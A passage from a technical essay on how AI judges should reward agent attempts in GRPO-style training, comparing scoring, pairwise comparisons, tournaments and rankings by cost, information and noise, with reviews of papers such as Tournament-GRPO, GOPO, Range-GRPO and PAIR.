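If each prompt includes a shared beginning only once, as in RULER, the number of tokens saved depends on the format. Suppose all eight Lisbon runs share the first ten of their thirty steps, and all steps are the same length. A group ranking then takes 5.7L tokens instead of 8L, a seeded bracket 23.3L instead of 28L, and all pairs 46.7L instead of 56L. Separate scoring still takes 8L because each call must include the beginning as context.

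Software can save more by storing its computations for text that begins several prompts, so the judge processes the first ten steps only once across all its calls. This reduces separate scoring to 5.7L, the same as group ranking, and comparing all pairs to 37.7L. It also helps a little when attempts have no common beginning, because the software can reuse its work on an attempt that comes first in several comparisons.

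The judge could read even less if it wrote a critique of each attempt once, then compared only the critiques. With 500-token critiques, comparing all pairs of 20,000-token attempts would take about 190,000 tokens of reading instead of 1,120,000. But a critique written before the judge sees the other attempts may omit something that matters only in comparison.

Showing judges less of each attempt reduces the reading in every format. Sun and colleagues normally gave their judges an attempt's last five screenshots and the text of all its thoughts and actions. Reducing the screenshots to three changed average accuracy by less than half a point. Such changes to the screenshots altered 5–7% of individual verdicts, but rerunning the same judge on the same material, with some randomness, altered 6–9%. Removing the thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts.

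Lù and colleagues gave judges tools to search the recordings and open screenshots as needed. On their harder set, GPT-5.5 had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) of 80.9% with tools and 68.6% when it received the whole recording at once. A smaller Qwen model did worse with tools, at 70.4% compared with 77.6% without them. With tools, GPT-5.5 opened only about 12 screenshots per recording but used more than 500,000 input tokens, probably because each new request resent much of the earlier material.

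### The price of a judgment

Lù and colleagues put the cost of judging one recording at $0.40 for GPT-5.5 with tools and $0.66 for Claude Opus 4.7. Sun and colleagues had their judges read a fixed selection. Judging 1,019 attempts once cost them about $100 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5, or roughly 10 and 4 cents per attempt.

A training run with 600 updates, 16 tasks per update and eight attempts per task produces 76,800 attempts. At Sun and colleagues' prices, scoring each attempt once would cost about $7,500 with Claude Opus 4.8 or $3,400 with GPT-5.5. Comparing every pair of attempts at a task means reading each attempt seven times, so it would cost about $53,000 or $24,000 if the price rose in proportion.

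The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of format. Sun and colleagues found that one judge was 42 times cheaper than another but only about 3 points less accurate on their full set of attempts. Comparing all pairs in both orders with the cheaper judge would cost a third as much as scoring each attempt separately with the expensive one. On the hardest attempts, however, the best of the cheap judges was 57.0% accurate, compared with 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. The judges assessed one attempt at a time, so these results don't show how well a cheap judge would compare two.

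### A test with the judge, data and policy held fixed

*Tournament-GRPO* comes closest to testing whether the extra judging is worthwhile. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, learns to write research reports using a search tool and a web page reader. It makes eight attempts at each task. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judges them using a rubric of five to seven items, which GPT-4o wrote for each task before training.

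The proposed method is a repeated knock-out tournament:

1. The program shuffles the eight attempts and puts them into four pairs.
2. The judge picks a winner from each pair. The winner gets a point and goes through to the next round.
3. Two more rounds leave a single winner, after seven judge calls in total.
4. The program repeats the tournament with new random pairings and adds up the points.
5. It rescales the totals so that the best attempt gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then adds 1 for each attempt that follows the required format. GRPO uses the result as the reward.

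One tournament gives a rough ranking. The winner gets three points, the runner-up two, the losing semi-finalists one each and the other four none. If all the attempts follow the format, their GRPO advantages are 2.02 for the winner, 1.07 for the runner-up, 0.12 for each losing semi-finalist and −0.83 for each of the rest. Even if the judge never errs, the second-best attempt has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and getting the same advantage as the worst. *ArenaRL* uses seeding to prevent this, while *Tournament-GRPO* repeats the tournament. Over three tournaments, the chance that the two meet in the first round every time is 1 in 343.

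The experiment compares this method with win rates over all pairs and with five versions of absolute scoring. In two of those, the judge gives each report one overall score, which GRPO or Dr. GRPO turns into advantages. In the other three, the judge scores each rubric item in a separate call, and the learner uses GRPO, Dr. GRPO or GDPO, the last of which normalises the parts of a reward separately. According to the prompts, the judge assesses the agents' responses in every format, so the comparison seems to avoid the problem in *ArenaRL*, where one judge received more material than the other.

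The next table gives scores out of 100 on a benchmark of research reports. The hours cover the first epoch (the first pass through the training data).

| Reward | Judge calls per task | Hours | After first epoch | After second epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 0 | none | 32.13 | not applicable |
| Absolute scores, average of five versions | 8 (as reported) | 11.5 | 38.98 | 39.79 |
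| Absolute scores with GDPO | 40–56 | not given | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Tournament, one repeat | 7 | 59.7 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Tournament, two repeats | 14 | 62.9 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Tournament, three repeats | 21 | 67.8 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
| Tournament, four repeats | 28 | 73.1 | 46.33 | 55.04 |

After the first epoch, three repeats scored 6 points higher than all pairs, used a quarter fewer calls and took 24% less time. They scored 13 points higher than the average absolute baseline but took almost six times as long.

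### What the hours and calls measure

The reported eight calls apply only to the versions of absolute scoring that give one overall score. With six rubric items, each of the other three versions needs 48 calls per task, so the average over all five versions is about 32 calls, more than comparing all pairs needs. In those three versions, the judge also reads each report about six times, which is more reading than the 42L for three tournament repeats and nearly as much as for all pairs.

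The number of judge calls doesn't explain the hours either. The run with one tournament repeat used seven calls per task but took 59.7 hours, five times as long as the average absolute run. Going from one repeat to four added 21 calls per task but only 13.4 hours. At that rate, a tournament run with no judging would have taken about 55 hours. All pairs and four tournament repeats use the same number of calls and amount of reading, yet their running times differed by more than 15 hours.

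Something other than judging must account for most of the time. The policies may have learned to search more or write longer reports under some rewards, or the runs may have used the hardware differently. Tournament rounds have to run one after another, but that doesn't explain why comparing all pairs took longest, since those comparisons could all run at once. A developer therefore shouldn't expect pairwise judging to make training eight times slower just because training was that much slower here.

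### How much weight the scores can bear

Each score comes from a single training run, and the number of repeats doesn't explain how much the scores vary. More repeats should make the rewards less noisy, but the first-epoch score was lower with four repeats (46.33) than with three (52.28). The run with three repeats led after the first epoch, then fell to 47.81 and finished behind both all pairs and GDPO. *Tournament-GRPO* attributes such reversals to an interaction between the tournament's design and the stage of training. That is possible, but chance differences between runs would produce the same pattern.

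The headline gain of 4.52 points over all-pairs comparison comes from the best of ten tournament settings. The researchers tried five numbers of repeats with each of two tournament designs. On average, the ten settings scored 47.1 after the first epoch, less than a point above all pairs, and 51.8 after the second, about a point above both all pairs and GDPO.

In the second of those designs, the judge sees four attempts at a time and picks two winners, until two attempts remain. This takes only three calls and 12L tokens per repeat. With one repeat, the design scored 48.79 after the first epoch and 53.14 after the second, beating all pairs both times with less than a quarter of the tokens. The result is worth replicating, especially because three repeats of the same design scored only 42.60 and 46.04.

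The same model that judged the training attempts also graded the benchmark, so a policy could score well by learning that judge's preferences. The researchers therefore had a different Qwen model grade the reports from the first-epoch policies. All four tournaments in the table still led, with 38.6 to 43.1, followed by all pairs with 35.5 and GDPO with 33.5, but four repeats now beat three by more than 4 points. Among the five versions of absolute scoring, GRPO with rubric items fell from first under the training judge to last. Repeating this grading three times changed the scores very little, which shows that the second judge was consistent but doesn't show that another training run would give the same result.

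Further experiments support the direction of the result. Tournaments beat absolute scoring with GRPO in one experiment with a smaller policy and another with a different training judge, though neither included GDPO or all pairs. On a medical benchmark, the tournaments scored 51.1 to 52.5, all pairs scored 51.7, and the absolute versions scored 48.2 to 50.6.

GDPO's result complicates the case for relative judgments. After the second epoch, absolute scoring with GDPO did as well as comparing all pairs, while the other four absolute versions scored between 32 and 42. GDPO and the other two rubric versions used the same kind of judgment, so GDPO's late lead over them must come from how the learner combined the scores, or from chance.

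The format reward may partly explain the tournaments' advantage over ordinary absolute scoring. Tournament rewards for quality always range from 0 to 1, the same range as the format reward, while overall scores between 7 and 8 out of 10 span only 0.1 on that scale. With such a narrow range, GRPO would mostly reinforce correct formatting in a group where some reports break the format, even if the judge had ordered the reports perfectly. Normalising the two rewards separately reduces this problem. Some of the advantage could therefore come from the rescaling, which a program could apply to absolute scores without extra judge calls.

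A fairer test would have the judge read the same number of tokens for every format and give every format the same range of rewards. If each attempt is L tokens long, 56L tokens are enough to compare all pairs of eight attempts once, run a seeded bracket in both orders, average seven separate scores per attempt, or average seven group rankings with the attempts in different orders. With several training runs per format, researchers could tell whether the format matters when judging effort is equal.

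## How much the learner gets from each label

For the same amount of reading, a judge can compare all pairs of eight attempts once or score every attempt seven times. Which method gives the learner better advantages depends on how much information each judgment provides about the differences between attempts, and on how much of that information remains after a program turns the judgments into rewards.

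A label with $N$ possible answers carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits of information, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities. A comparison without ties therefore carries at most 1 bit. A strict ranking of four attempts has 24 possible orders and carries at most 4.6 bits, while a ranking of eight has 40,320 and carries at most 15.3. Comparing all 28 pairs in a group of eight also yields at most 15.3 bits, rather than 28, if the verdicts contain no cycles, because they then amount to a ranking. Eight scores on a ten-point scale could carry up to 26.6 bits.

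Real judgments carry far less information. If two plans are equally likely to be the better one and the judge is right 73% of the time, its verdict carries 0.16 bits. At 95% accuracy, it carries 0.71 bits. A judge that gives every plan an 8 provides no information, however fine its scale. The bit count also includes information that GRPO discards, such as whether all eight plans were good. For training, a more useful measure is how precisely the judgments determine the differences in quality between plans.

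### A break-even rule

The following rule is an original calculation, not a published result. Suppose each score equals the attempt's true quality plus an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. When comparing, suppose the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and prefers attempt $i$ to attempt $j$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(q_i-q_j)/s}},$$

where $q$ is true quality and the scale $s$ measures how blurred the judge's comparisons are. If $s$ is 0.1, an attempt that is better by 0.1 wins 73% of the time. If $s$ is 0.05, it wins 88% of the time.

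Statisticians measure the precision of such data by its Fisher information. With plenty of data, the inverse of this quantity is the variance of the best estimate. One comparison has information $p(1-p)/s^2$ about the difference in quality. For closely matched attempts $p$ is about 1/2, so the information is $1/(4s^2)$. Scoring both attempts and subtracting gives a difference with variance $2\sigma^2$, or information $1/(2\sigma^2)$. The judge reads each attempt once either way, so comparing is more informative when

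$$\frac{1}{4s^2} > \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad s < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.71\sigma.$$

In a group of eight, scoring each attempt seven times gives the difference between any two attempts a variance of $2\sigma^2/7$. If all pairs are compared instead, the direct comparison of two attempts contributes $1/(4s^2)$ to the inverse variance of their difference, and indirect comparisons through each of the other six attempts contribute $1/(8s^2)$ each. The total is $1/s^2$, so the variance is $s^2$, and comparing is more precise only if $s$ is below about $0.53\sigma$. The requirement is stricter because each score helps determine seven differences, while a comparison directly measures only one.

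A similar calculation covers group rankings, if the judge follows the Plackett–Luce model with the same scale.

| Relative format | Same reading spent on scores | Relative format wins if |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison of two attempts | 1 score each | $s < 0.71\sigma$ |
| All pairs of eight attempts | 7 scores each | $s < 0.53\sigma$ |
| One ranking of eight attempts | 1 score each | $s < 0.87\sigma$ |

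Suppose a judge gains nothing from seeing two attempts together. It privately scores each one, with normally distributed errors, and reports only which score was higher. For attempts of similar quality, its $s$ is about $0.89\sigma$. Seeing the attempts together must reduce a judge's error by a fifth from this baseline before one comparison is worth two scores, and by two-fifths before comparing all pairs of eight attempts is worthwhile.

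A group ranking needs hardly any such improvement, provided the judge compares eight attempts as precisely as two. It may be less precise with eight, because a longer prompt gives it more to keep track of. But for the same amount of reading, rankings carry 2.6 times as much information as pairwise comparisons, so they remain more informative until $s$ is 1.6 times as large.

To apply the rule, a developer needs to measure the noise in both scores and comparisons. Suppose repeated scores of the same Lisbon plan have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the judge prefers B to C, which is worse by 0.1, in 85% of comparisons. Then $s$ is about 0.058, or $0.58\sigma$. With this judge, comparing works better than scoring for two close plans. For eight plans, averaging seven scores per plan is slightly better than comparing every pair.

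Yagubyan's experiments with repeated judgments, in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, allow a rough estimate of $s$ for two real judges. If we assume every pair had the average gap in scores, $s$ is about $0.17\sigma$ for one judge and $0.33\sigma$ for the other, both well below every threshold in the table. However, this estimate measures how repeatable the verdicts were, and the judges may have been repeating a preference for style.

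### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that errors are independent, so more judging reduces them. If a judge is stricter in some calls than in others, the variation adds noise to separate scores but cancels when the judge compares attempts in the same call. This is one reason $s$ can be smaller than $\sigma$ would suggest.

Repeated scoring does not remove a bias that stays the same from call to call and favours some attempts over others. Suppose the judge always overrates C by 0.1 because C sounds confident. With $\sigma$ at 0.1, averaging seven scores per attempt reduces the random error in the difference between B and C to about 0.05, but the bias remains 0.1. Comparing all pairs leaves the same bias if tone affects the judge equally in both formats. If a confident tone affects the judge more in comparisons, as Tripathi and colleagues found, comparing can satisfy the rule and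 still produce worse rewards.

The rule also applies only to close attempts. As the gap between two attempts grows, the verdict becomes more predictable and gives less information about the size of the gap. When one attempt leads by $5s$, a comparison gives less than 3% of the information it would give at a tie. A score with constant noise is equally precise for large and small gaps. For a group like the original Lisbon four, where D is far behind, scores therefore have an advantage that the thresholds don't account for.

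A person who can remember all eight attempts can compare every pair after reading each attempt once. Comparing all pairs then beats giving each attempt a single score as long as $s$ is below $1.41\sigma$. The true threshold is lower, because 28 verdicts from one person's memory aren't independent.

### Experiments with online workers

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) points out that scores are guaranteed to be at least as informative as comparisons only if people compare items by scoring each one and subtracting. In that case, a program could compute the same comparison from the two scores, and processing data never adds information.

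The experiment covered seven tasks, with 100 online workers each. Workers were randomly assigned either to give a number for each item or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. The table uses the revised figures from *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) for the five tasks with known answers. The last column is a rough conversion of the error rates into noise, which assumes that all the pairs in a task are equally far apart.

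| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors from scores | Implied reduction in noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 39% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 15% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 12% |
| Numbers of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 20% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 34% |

Comparing was more accurate on all five tasks. But by the break-even rule, only the circles and piano notes clearly exceed the one-fifth reduction needed for a single pair, and only the circles come close to the two-fifths needed for all pairs of eight. On the other two tasks, Shah and colleagues measured disagreement between workers, which comparing raised from 42% to 44% for advertising taglines and lowered from 35% to 31% for the relevance of search results.

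Workers finished the comparison version in 44–73% of the time, but it presented the items in pairs, so they may have given only about half as many answers.

Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five workers at a time to estimate the underlying numbers. For city distances, the squared error was 0.330 with scores and 0.168 with comparisons, but I would discount this result. The 2014 paper reported 46% errors from distance scores, and the 2015 paper lowered that figure to 20% but left the combined results unchanged. The combined scores had a rank correlation of 0.085 with the true distances, which means about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order and fits only the older figure. For spelling and piano notes, the squared errors of the two formats differed by less than their uncertainty, although comparisons recovered the order better.

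### What the theory guarantees

The theoretical results of Shah and colleagues assume normally distributed errors, a known limit on how far qualities can spread, and a large number $n$ of judgments divided evenly among $d$ items or all their pairs. If scores have noise $\sigma_c$, the mean squared error per item is

$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}.$$

For comparisons with noise $\sigma_o$, the worst-case error is a constant times $d\sigma_o^2/n$. Both errors shrink at the same rate, so the choice between scoring and comparing depends on the two noise levels and the spread of qualities, not on the number of items $d$ or judgments $n$.

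The 2014 paper gives only a range for the constant, from $0.0008\kappa$ to $5/\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is close to 0.25 when all items are nearly equal and smaller when they are further apart. Even for nearly equal items, comparing is guaranteed to be better only if its noise is less than about a ninth of the noise in scores, and scoring is guaranteed to be better only if comparisons are at least about 70 times as noisy as scores. Shah and colleagues leave the exact boundary to future work and advise developers to measure both noise levels on a few items with known answers.

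They also count a comparison as one judgment, the same as a score. This suits photographs and piano notes better than thirty-step attempts, because comparing two attempts takes twice as much reading as scoring one.

Another theory concerns labels pooled across many tasks to train a scorer. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. They compare two ways to learn the weights from rankings of $K$ replies. One fits the model to whole rankings, and the other splits each ranking into $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treats them as separate comparisons. OpenAI used the second method for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model.

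Fitting whole rankings and splitting them into pairs both find the right weights with enough data, but fitting whole rankings gives less variable estimates in large samples. Splitting treats pairs from one ranking as if they were independent. By the same calculation as in the break-even table, the 28 pairs in a ranking of eight closely matched attempts are worth about 11 independent comparisons.

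Zhu and colleagues also prove that a scorer's estimates can converge while a policy that relies on them still does badly. In some cases, a policy that always picks the highest-scoring reply falls short of the best possible reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. This happens because a reply that is rare in the data can get a high score by chance, and the policy then chooses it. A pessimistic method, which lowers the scores of poorly represented replies, avoids this under certain conditions on the data. For agents, this is a reason to label attempts by the current policy, since a scorer trained on older attempts may be least reliable on the new behaviour that training encourages.

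### What a ranking throws away

A correct ranking can still produce wrong advantages. Zhang and colleagues assign evenly spaced rewards to ranks, which in the Lisbon group gives C an advantage of −0.45 instead of 0.19, so training discourages C even though it is a decent plan. Repeating the ranking doesn't help, because a judge that never errs returns the same order each time.

*From Absolute to Relative* (2026), which adds ranks to group-based training, describes the same problem. A valid solution can get a negative advantage just because the rest of its group is better. Its method clips the advantages of valid solutions to avoid penalising them. But a ranking can't show that C is valid, so this clipping also needs an absolute judgment.

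A strict ranking also produces the same advantages for eight nearly identical attempts as for eight very different ones. The top four get 1.53, 1.09, 0.65 and 0.22, and the bottom four get the same values with a minus sign. Using scores with GRPO would only partly avoid this, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which fixes the sum of the squared advantages at eight whenever the rewards are unequal. The total signal is therefore the same size in both groups.

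Ranking loses information about the size of differences in quality. This is clearer with Dr. GRPO, which preserves the size of reward differences because it doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the qualities in one group are evenly spaced from 0.20 to 0.90, and in another from 0.80 to 0.87. With accurate scores, Dr. GRPO gives the first group advantages ten times larger. With rewards based on strict ranks, it gives both groups the same advantages, so trivial differences affect the learner as much as large ones. Letting the judge declare ties partly prevents this.

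### When the sizes of the gaps are wrong

Discarding the gaps between scores can help if they are misleading. Suppose a scorer gives the Lisbon plans 5.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.9. The order is right, but the scorer greatly exaggerates A's lead. GRPO gives advantages of 1.73, −0.50, −0.56 and −0.67, with a mean squared error of 0.82. Replacing the scores with ranks reduces the error to 0.17, although C's advantage is still negative.

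Scorers trained on comparisons may be prone to such mistakes, because comparisons carry little information about large gaps. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 5 means a 99.3% chance of winning and a lead of 7 means 99.9%, and telling these apart takes many comparisons.

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether discarding the gaps between scores improves training. Its method, group ordinal policy optimisation, keeps only the order of the scores from an ordinary scorer. The best reply gets an advantage of 2, the worst gets −2, and the others are evenly spaced between them, so four replies get 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2. Comparing GOPO with GRPO isolates the effect of discarding the gaps better than changing the judge does, because both methods use the same scorer and need the same amount of judging.

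The GOPO experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on summarisation, chat and instruction following with eight replies per prompt. GPT-5 compared replies from the two policies after the same number of training steps. It chose the better reply on each of five criteria, and the reply that won the most criteria won the comparison. With the largest model, GOPO won an average of 57% of comparisons on summaries and 53% on chat across eight stages of training and three sampling settings. Five of the 24 chat results were below 50%. At the end of training, GOPO's 4-billion-parameter model won between 49% and 54% of comparisons on summaries, depending on the sampling setting.

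The gain in speed was larger. GOPO reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half the steps, and GPT-5 rated the earlier GOPO policy about as good as the final GRPO policy.

Part of this may come from the size of the advantages. GRPO's squared advantages average 1. For GOPO with a group of $G$ replies, the average is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)},$$

which is 1.71 for eight replies. GOPO's advantages are thus about 31% larger, quite apart from the information it discards. Common optimisers cancel much of a constant change in scale, but larger advantages still count for more against the penalty for drifting from the original model. Choi and colleagues themselves link the larger updates to faster drift and faster convergence. Training GRPO with its advantages multiplied by 1.31 would show how much of the gain came from using ranks.

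The results suggest that the policy needs little of the information in the gaps between a learned scorer's scores, at least for single replies to chat and summarisation prompts. They give less reason to discard the gaps when one attempt in a group failed an agent task outright, because the largest gap may then be the most important information in the scores.

### Discounting the gaps that are uncertain

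A developer doesn't have to trust all of the gaps or none of them. In *Range-GRPO*, Lee and colleagues give each attempt a range of plausible rewards and reduce the influence of differences that involve wide ranges. If attempt $i$'s range has midpoint $c_i$ and half-width $h_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\lambda}{h_i+h_j+\lambda}\,(c_i-c_j),$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly uncertainty counts. When every range shrinks to a point, this is the Dr. GRPO advantage.

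Their illustration has three attempts, and the third advantage column in the table uses $\lambda = 1$.

| Attempt | Range | Midpoint | Advantage from true reward | Advantage from midpoint | Advantage from Range-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30–1.00 | 0.65 | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.53 | 0.060 | −0.007 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.40–0.46 | 0.43 | −0.100 | −0.107 | −0.085 |

Attempt 2 is the best, but its advantage is slightly negative when only midpoints are used, because attempt 1 has a higher midpoint. Attempt 1's range is wide, so Range-GRPO multiplies the difference between attempts 1 and 2 by 0.72. It multiplies the more certain difference between attempts 2 and 3 by 0.94. Together, these weights make attempt 2's advantage positive. An earlier method, UARM, scales each attempt's whole advantage by that attempt's own uncertainty, which can never change the sign.

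Lee and colleagues set the ranges using tasks with known rewards. A judge describes each attempt, a small model predicts its reward from the description, and the typical size of the prediction errors determines how wide the ranges must be to contain the true reward at least 90% of the time. As the policy changes, the method gives more weight to the labelled attempts that most resemble the new ones. For the Lisbon task, a developer would first need trustworthy scores for a set of travel plans, and getting those scores is much of the original difficulty.

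On a small synthetic task, Range-GRPO reached 39.4% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for the best method that used a single number from each range. Each method was run three times, with standard deviations of 7.7 and 14.1 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 labelled mathematics questions and 1,024 unlabelled questions from other subjects. Range-GRPO averaged 42.7% on mathematics benchmarks and 56.6% on other benchmarks. TraPO, the strongest competing method, scored 40.6% and 52.9%, and UARM scored 39.1% and 50.0%. Training with labels for all the questions gave 41.9% and 57.8%. These results support the system as a whole, but no version used only the midpoints of the same ranges, so we can't tell how much the pairwise weighting contributed.

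An example from the training logs suggests that changing an advantage's sign may matter little. One correct answer had a midpoint of 0.738 in a group with a mean of 0.740. Range-GRPO made its advantage positive, but by the formula above the value changed only from −0.002 to about 0.003. Range-GRPO may help most by giving uncertain differences less weight throughout the group.

### Which pairs to compare

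When a developer can't run every comparison, the choice of pairs affects how much the learner gets from the rest. Shah and colleagues proved in 2015 that, as the number of items grows, comparing every item with one anchor reduces error at the same rate as comparing all pairs, and so does a sparse but well-connected design. Chains and rings, in which each item is compared only with its neighbours, do worse because errors accumulate along them. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with online workers, for the same number of comparisons, comparing all pairs generally gave the lowest error and the chain gave the highest.

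In a group of eight attempts, constant factors matter more than rates. The next table applies the break-even model to five designs. The variance is an average over all pairs of attempts, and the last column adjusts for the different number of comparisons in each design.

| Design for eight close attempts | Comparisons | Variance of a difference | Relative to all pairs, for equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|
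| All pairs | 28 | $1.0s^2$ | 1.00 |
| Three opponents each | 12 | $2.8s^2$ | 1.18 |
| Ring | 8 | $6.0s^2$ | 1.71 |
| One anchor | 7 | $7.0s^2$ | 1.75 |
| Chain | 7 | $12.0s^2$ | 3.00 |

With eight attempts, comparing each one with three others, arranged like the edges of a cube, takes fewer than half as many comparisons as comparing every pair and loses little precision per comparison. Comparing every attempt with a single anchor is much less efficient because the difference between any two other attempts depends on two noisy comparisons. At this size, the anchor is no better than a ring, where each attempt is compared with its two neighbors, but it is clearly better when there are many attempts.

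These designs fix the pairs in advance. If a developer can choose pairs based on earlier verdicts, extra calls are usually more useful on close pairs. In the Lisbon group, with Bradley–Terry strengths of 9, 8, 7 and 2, the judge wrongly prefers B to A 27% of the time and D to C 0.7% of the time. Swapping C and D in the ranking adds about five times as much error to the advantages as swapping A and B, but happens 40 times less often. A second verdict on A and B therefore prevents more error on average, unless the judge has a bias that could make it overlook D's missing lift.

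### More attempts or more judgments

The same budget could instead pay for more attempts. Nomand, Voss and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, show why an extra attempt is valuable. Let $g_i$ be the direction that makes attempt $i$ more likely. The RLOO update is exactly the average, over all pairs, of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(r_i-r_j)(g_i-g_j).$$

Adding an eighth attempt to a group of seven creates seven new pairs. Because those pairs overlap, the learner gets less from them than from seven independent pairs, but the formula still explains why an attempt's value depends on the rest of the group. Another success adds much more to a group of failures than to a group of successes, where it adds little.

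PAIR uses this to decide which attempts to finish. The policy writes the beginning of each attempt, and a small model predicts whether it will succeed. PAIR then randomly selects attempts to continue, giving higher probabilities to those likely to provide useful contrasts. It also corrects for this selection, because otherwise the kinds of pairs it tends to select would have too much influence on the update. If A has an 80% chance of being completed and D has a 50% chance, both are completed 40% of the time, so their pair gets a weight of 2.5 (1/0.4) when it appears.

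On mathematics and programming tasks with automatic tests, two small models trained with PAIR scored 1.2 and 1.4 points higher than with the best competing method, while generating about half as many tokens as full-group GRPO. A developer could use the same correction when a judge rates only some of the attempts. The correction is exact only when training omits both GRPO's division by the standard deviation and the usual limits on update size.

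None of these papers tests whether a fixed budget is better spent on extra attempts or on extra judgments of each attempt, but a simple approximation gives some guidance. Suppose attempts at a task vary in quality with variance $v$, the judge scores each one $m$ times with independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$, and the learner doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The noise in the update is then roughly proportional to $(v+\sigma^2/m)/K$. If generating an attempt costs $c_a$ and judging it once costs $c_j$, the total cost is $K(c_a+mc_j)$. For a fixed budget, the noise is lowest when

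$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{v}\cdot\frac{c_a}{c_j}}.$$

Suppose generating an attempt costs ten times as much as judging it. For the four good Lisbon plans, where the judge's noise was as large as the real spread, the formula gives about three scores per attempt, which produces 21% less noise than spending the same budget on more attempts with one score each. In the original group, the judge's errors were just as small but D was far behind, so one score per attempt is enough.

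The balance changes when the judge compares all pairs, since a ninth attempt requires eight more comparisons and a seventeenth requires sixteen. The formula also leaves out exploration. Zhang and colleagues attributed *ArenaRL*'s gains from larger groups to wider exploration, which can turn up a better plan in a way that extra judgments can't.

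## What is maximised when an attempt's reward depends on its rivals

Adding a ninth attempt to a group can change the win rates of the other eight, because each has one more rival, but it doesn't change their absolute scores. The usual argument for subtracting the group's mean reward relies on rewards that, like absolute scores, don't depend on the other attempts. It therefore isn't obvious what GRPO improves when rewards come from comparisons within the group.

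### Where the usual argument fails

Write $s(\tau)=\nabla\log\pi(\tau)$ for the direction that makes attempt $\tau$ more likely. Its average over the policy's attempts is zero. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other attempts from attempt 1's reward, which adds this term to the average update:

$$-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq 1}\mathbb{E}[r_j\,s(\tau_1)].$$

If each reward depends only on its own attempt, $r_j$ is independent of $\tau_1$ for $j \neq 1$. Each expectation then splits into $\mathbb{E}[r_j]\,\mathbb{E}[s(\tau_1)]$, which is zero, so subtracting these terms does not change the expected gradient.

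A plan's win rate depends on the other plans in its group. In a group of four, losing to plan A instead of beating it lowers plan B's win rate by 1/3. A strong plan A therefore lowers the rewards in its own baseline, so the expectation no longer splits.

### The α-identity

Gao and colleagues work out what the average update becomes. They define two quantities for an attempt:

$$\text{own}(\tau)=\mathbb{E}[r_1\mid\tau_1=\tau],\qquad \text{ext}(\tau)=\sum_{j=2}^{K}\mathbb{E}[r_j\mid\tau_1=\tau].$$

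The first is the reward the attempt can expect, averaged over the rivals the policy might produce. The second, its externality, is the total reward those rivals can expect when this attempt is in their group. With absolute scores, the externality is the same for every attempt. The group objective $J$ is the expected mean reward of the group. Up to a constant factor, all the updates they consider have the form

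$$g_\alpha=\mathbb{E}\left[(\text{own}(\tau)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(\tau))\,s(\tau)\right],$$

and differ only in $\alpha$, the weight on the externality.

The proof starts from the gradient of $J$, which multiplies $s(\tau_1)$ by the sum of all $K$ rewards in the group because an attempt can affect all of them. Averaging that sum over the possible rivals gives own + ext, so $\alpha=1$. RLOO multiplies $s(\tau_1)$ by attempt 1's reward minus the mean of the others, and the same averaging gives own − ext/(K−1), so $\alpha=-1/(K-1)$. GRPO without division by the standard deviation (Dr. GRPO's formula) has the same $\alpha$ as RLOO because the two differ only by a constant factor. A baseline from outside the group gives $\alpha=0$. The identity holds for any reward that treats an attempt's rivals symmetrically.

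GRPO thus gives an attempt credit for lowering its rivals' rewards. Gao and colleagues describe this as a zero-sum tournament, because each attempt's payoff is its reward minus the mean of the others, and these payoffs sum to zero. They propose Team-GRPO, which restores $\alpha=1$ by crediting each attempt with the change it makes to the group's mean reward. Let $m$ be that mean, and let $m_{-k}$ be the mean recomputed as if attempt $k$ had never been made. Attempt $k$ then gets the advantage

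$$A_k=K\,(m-m_{-k}).$$

When the rewards come from pairwise comparisons, this takes no extra judge calls.

### Win rates always sum to the same total

Each comparison awards one win, split equally in a tie. A group of $K$ has $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, and each win adds $1/(K-1)$ to a win rate, so the win rates always sum to $K/2$. In the Lisbon group, they sum to 1 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 0 = 2. The mean is therefore 1/2 for any policy, so the group objective is constant and its true gradient is zero. Team-GRPO would be useless here because the mean is still 1/2 when one attempt is left out of the comparisons, which gives every attempt an advantage of zero.

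GRPO does learn from win rates. Since the total is fixed, ext = K/2 − own, and

$$\text{own}+\alpha\,\text{ext}=(1-\alpha)\,\text{own}+\text{constant}.$$

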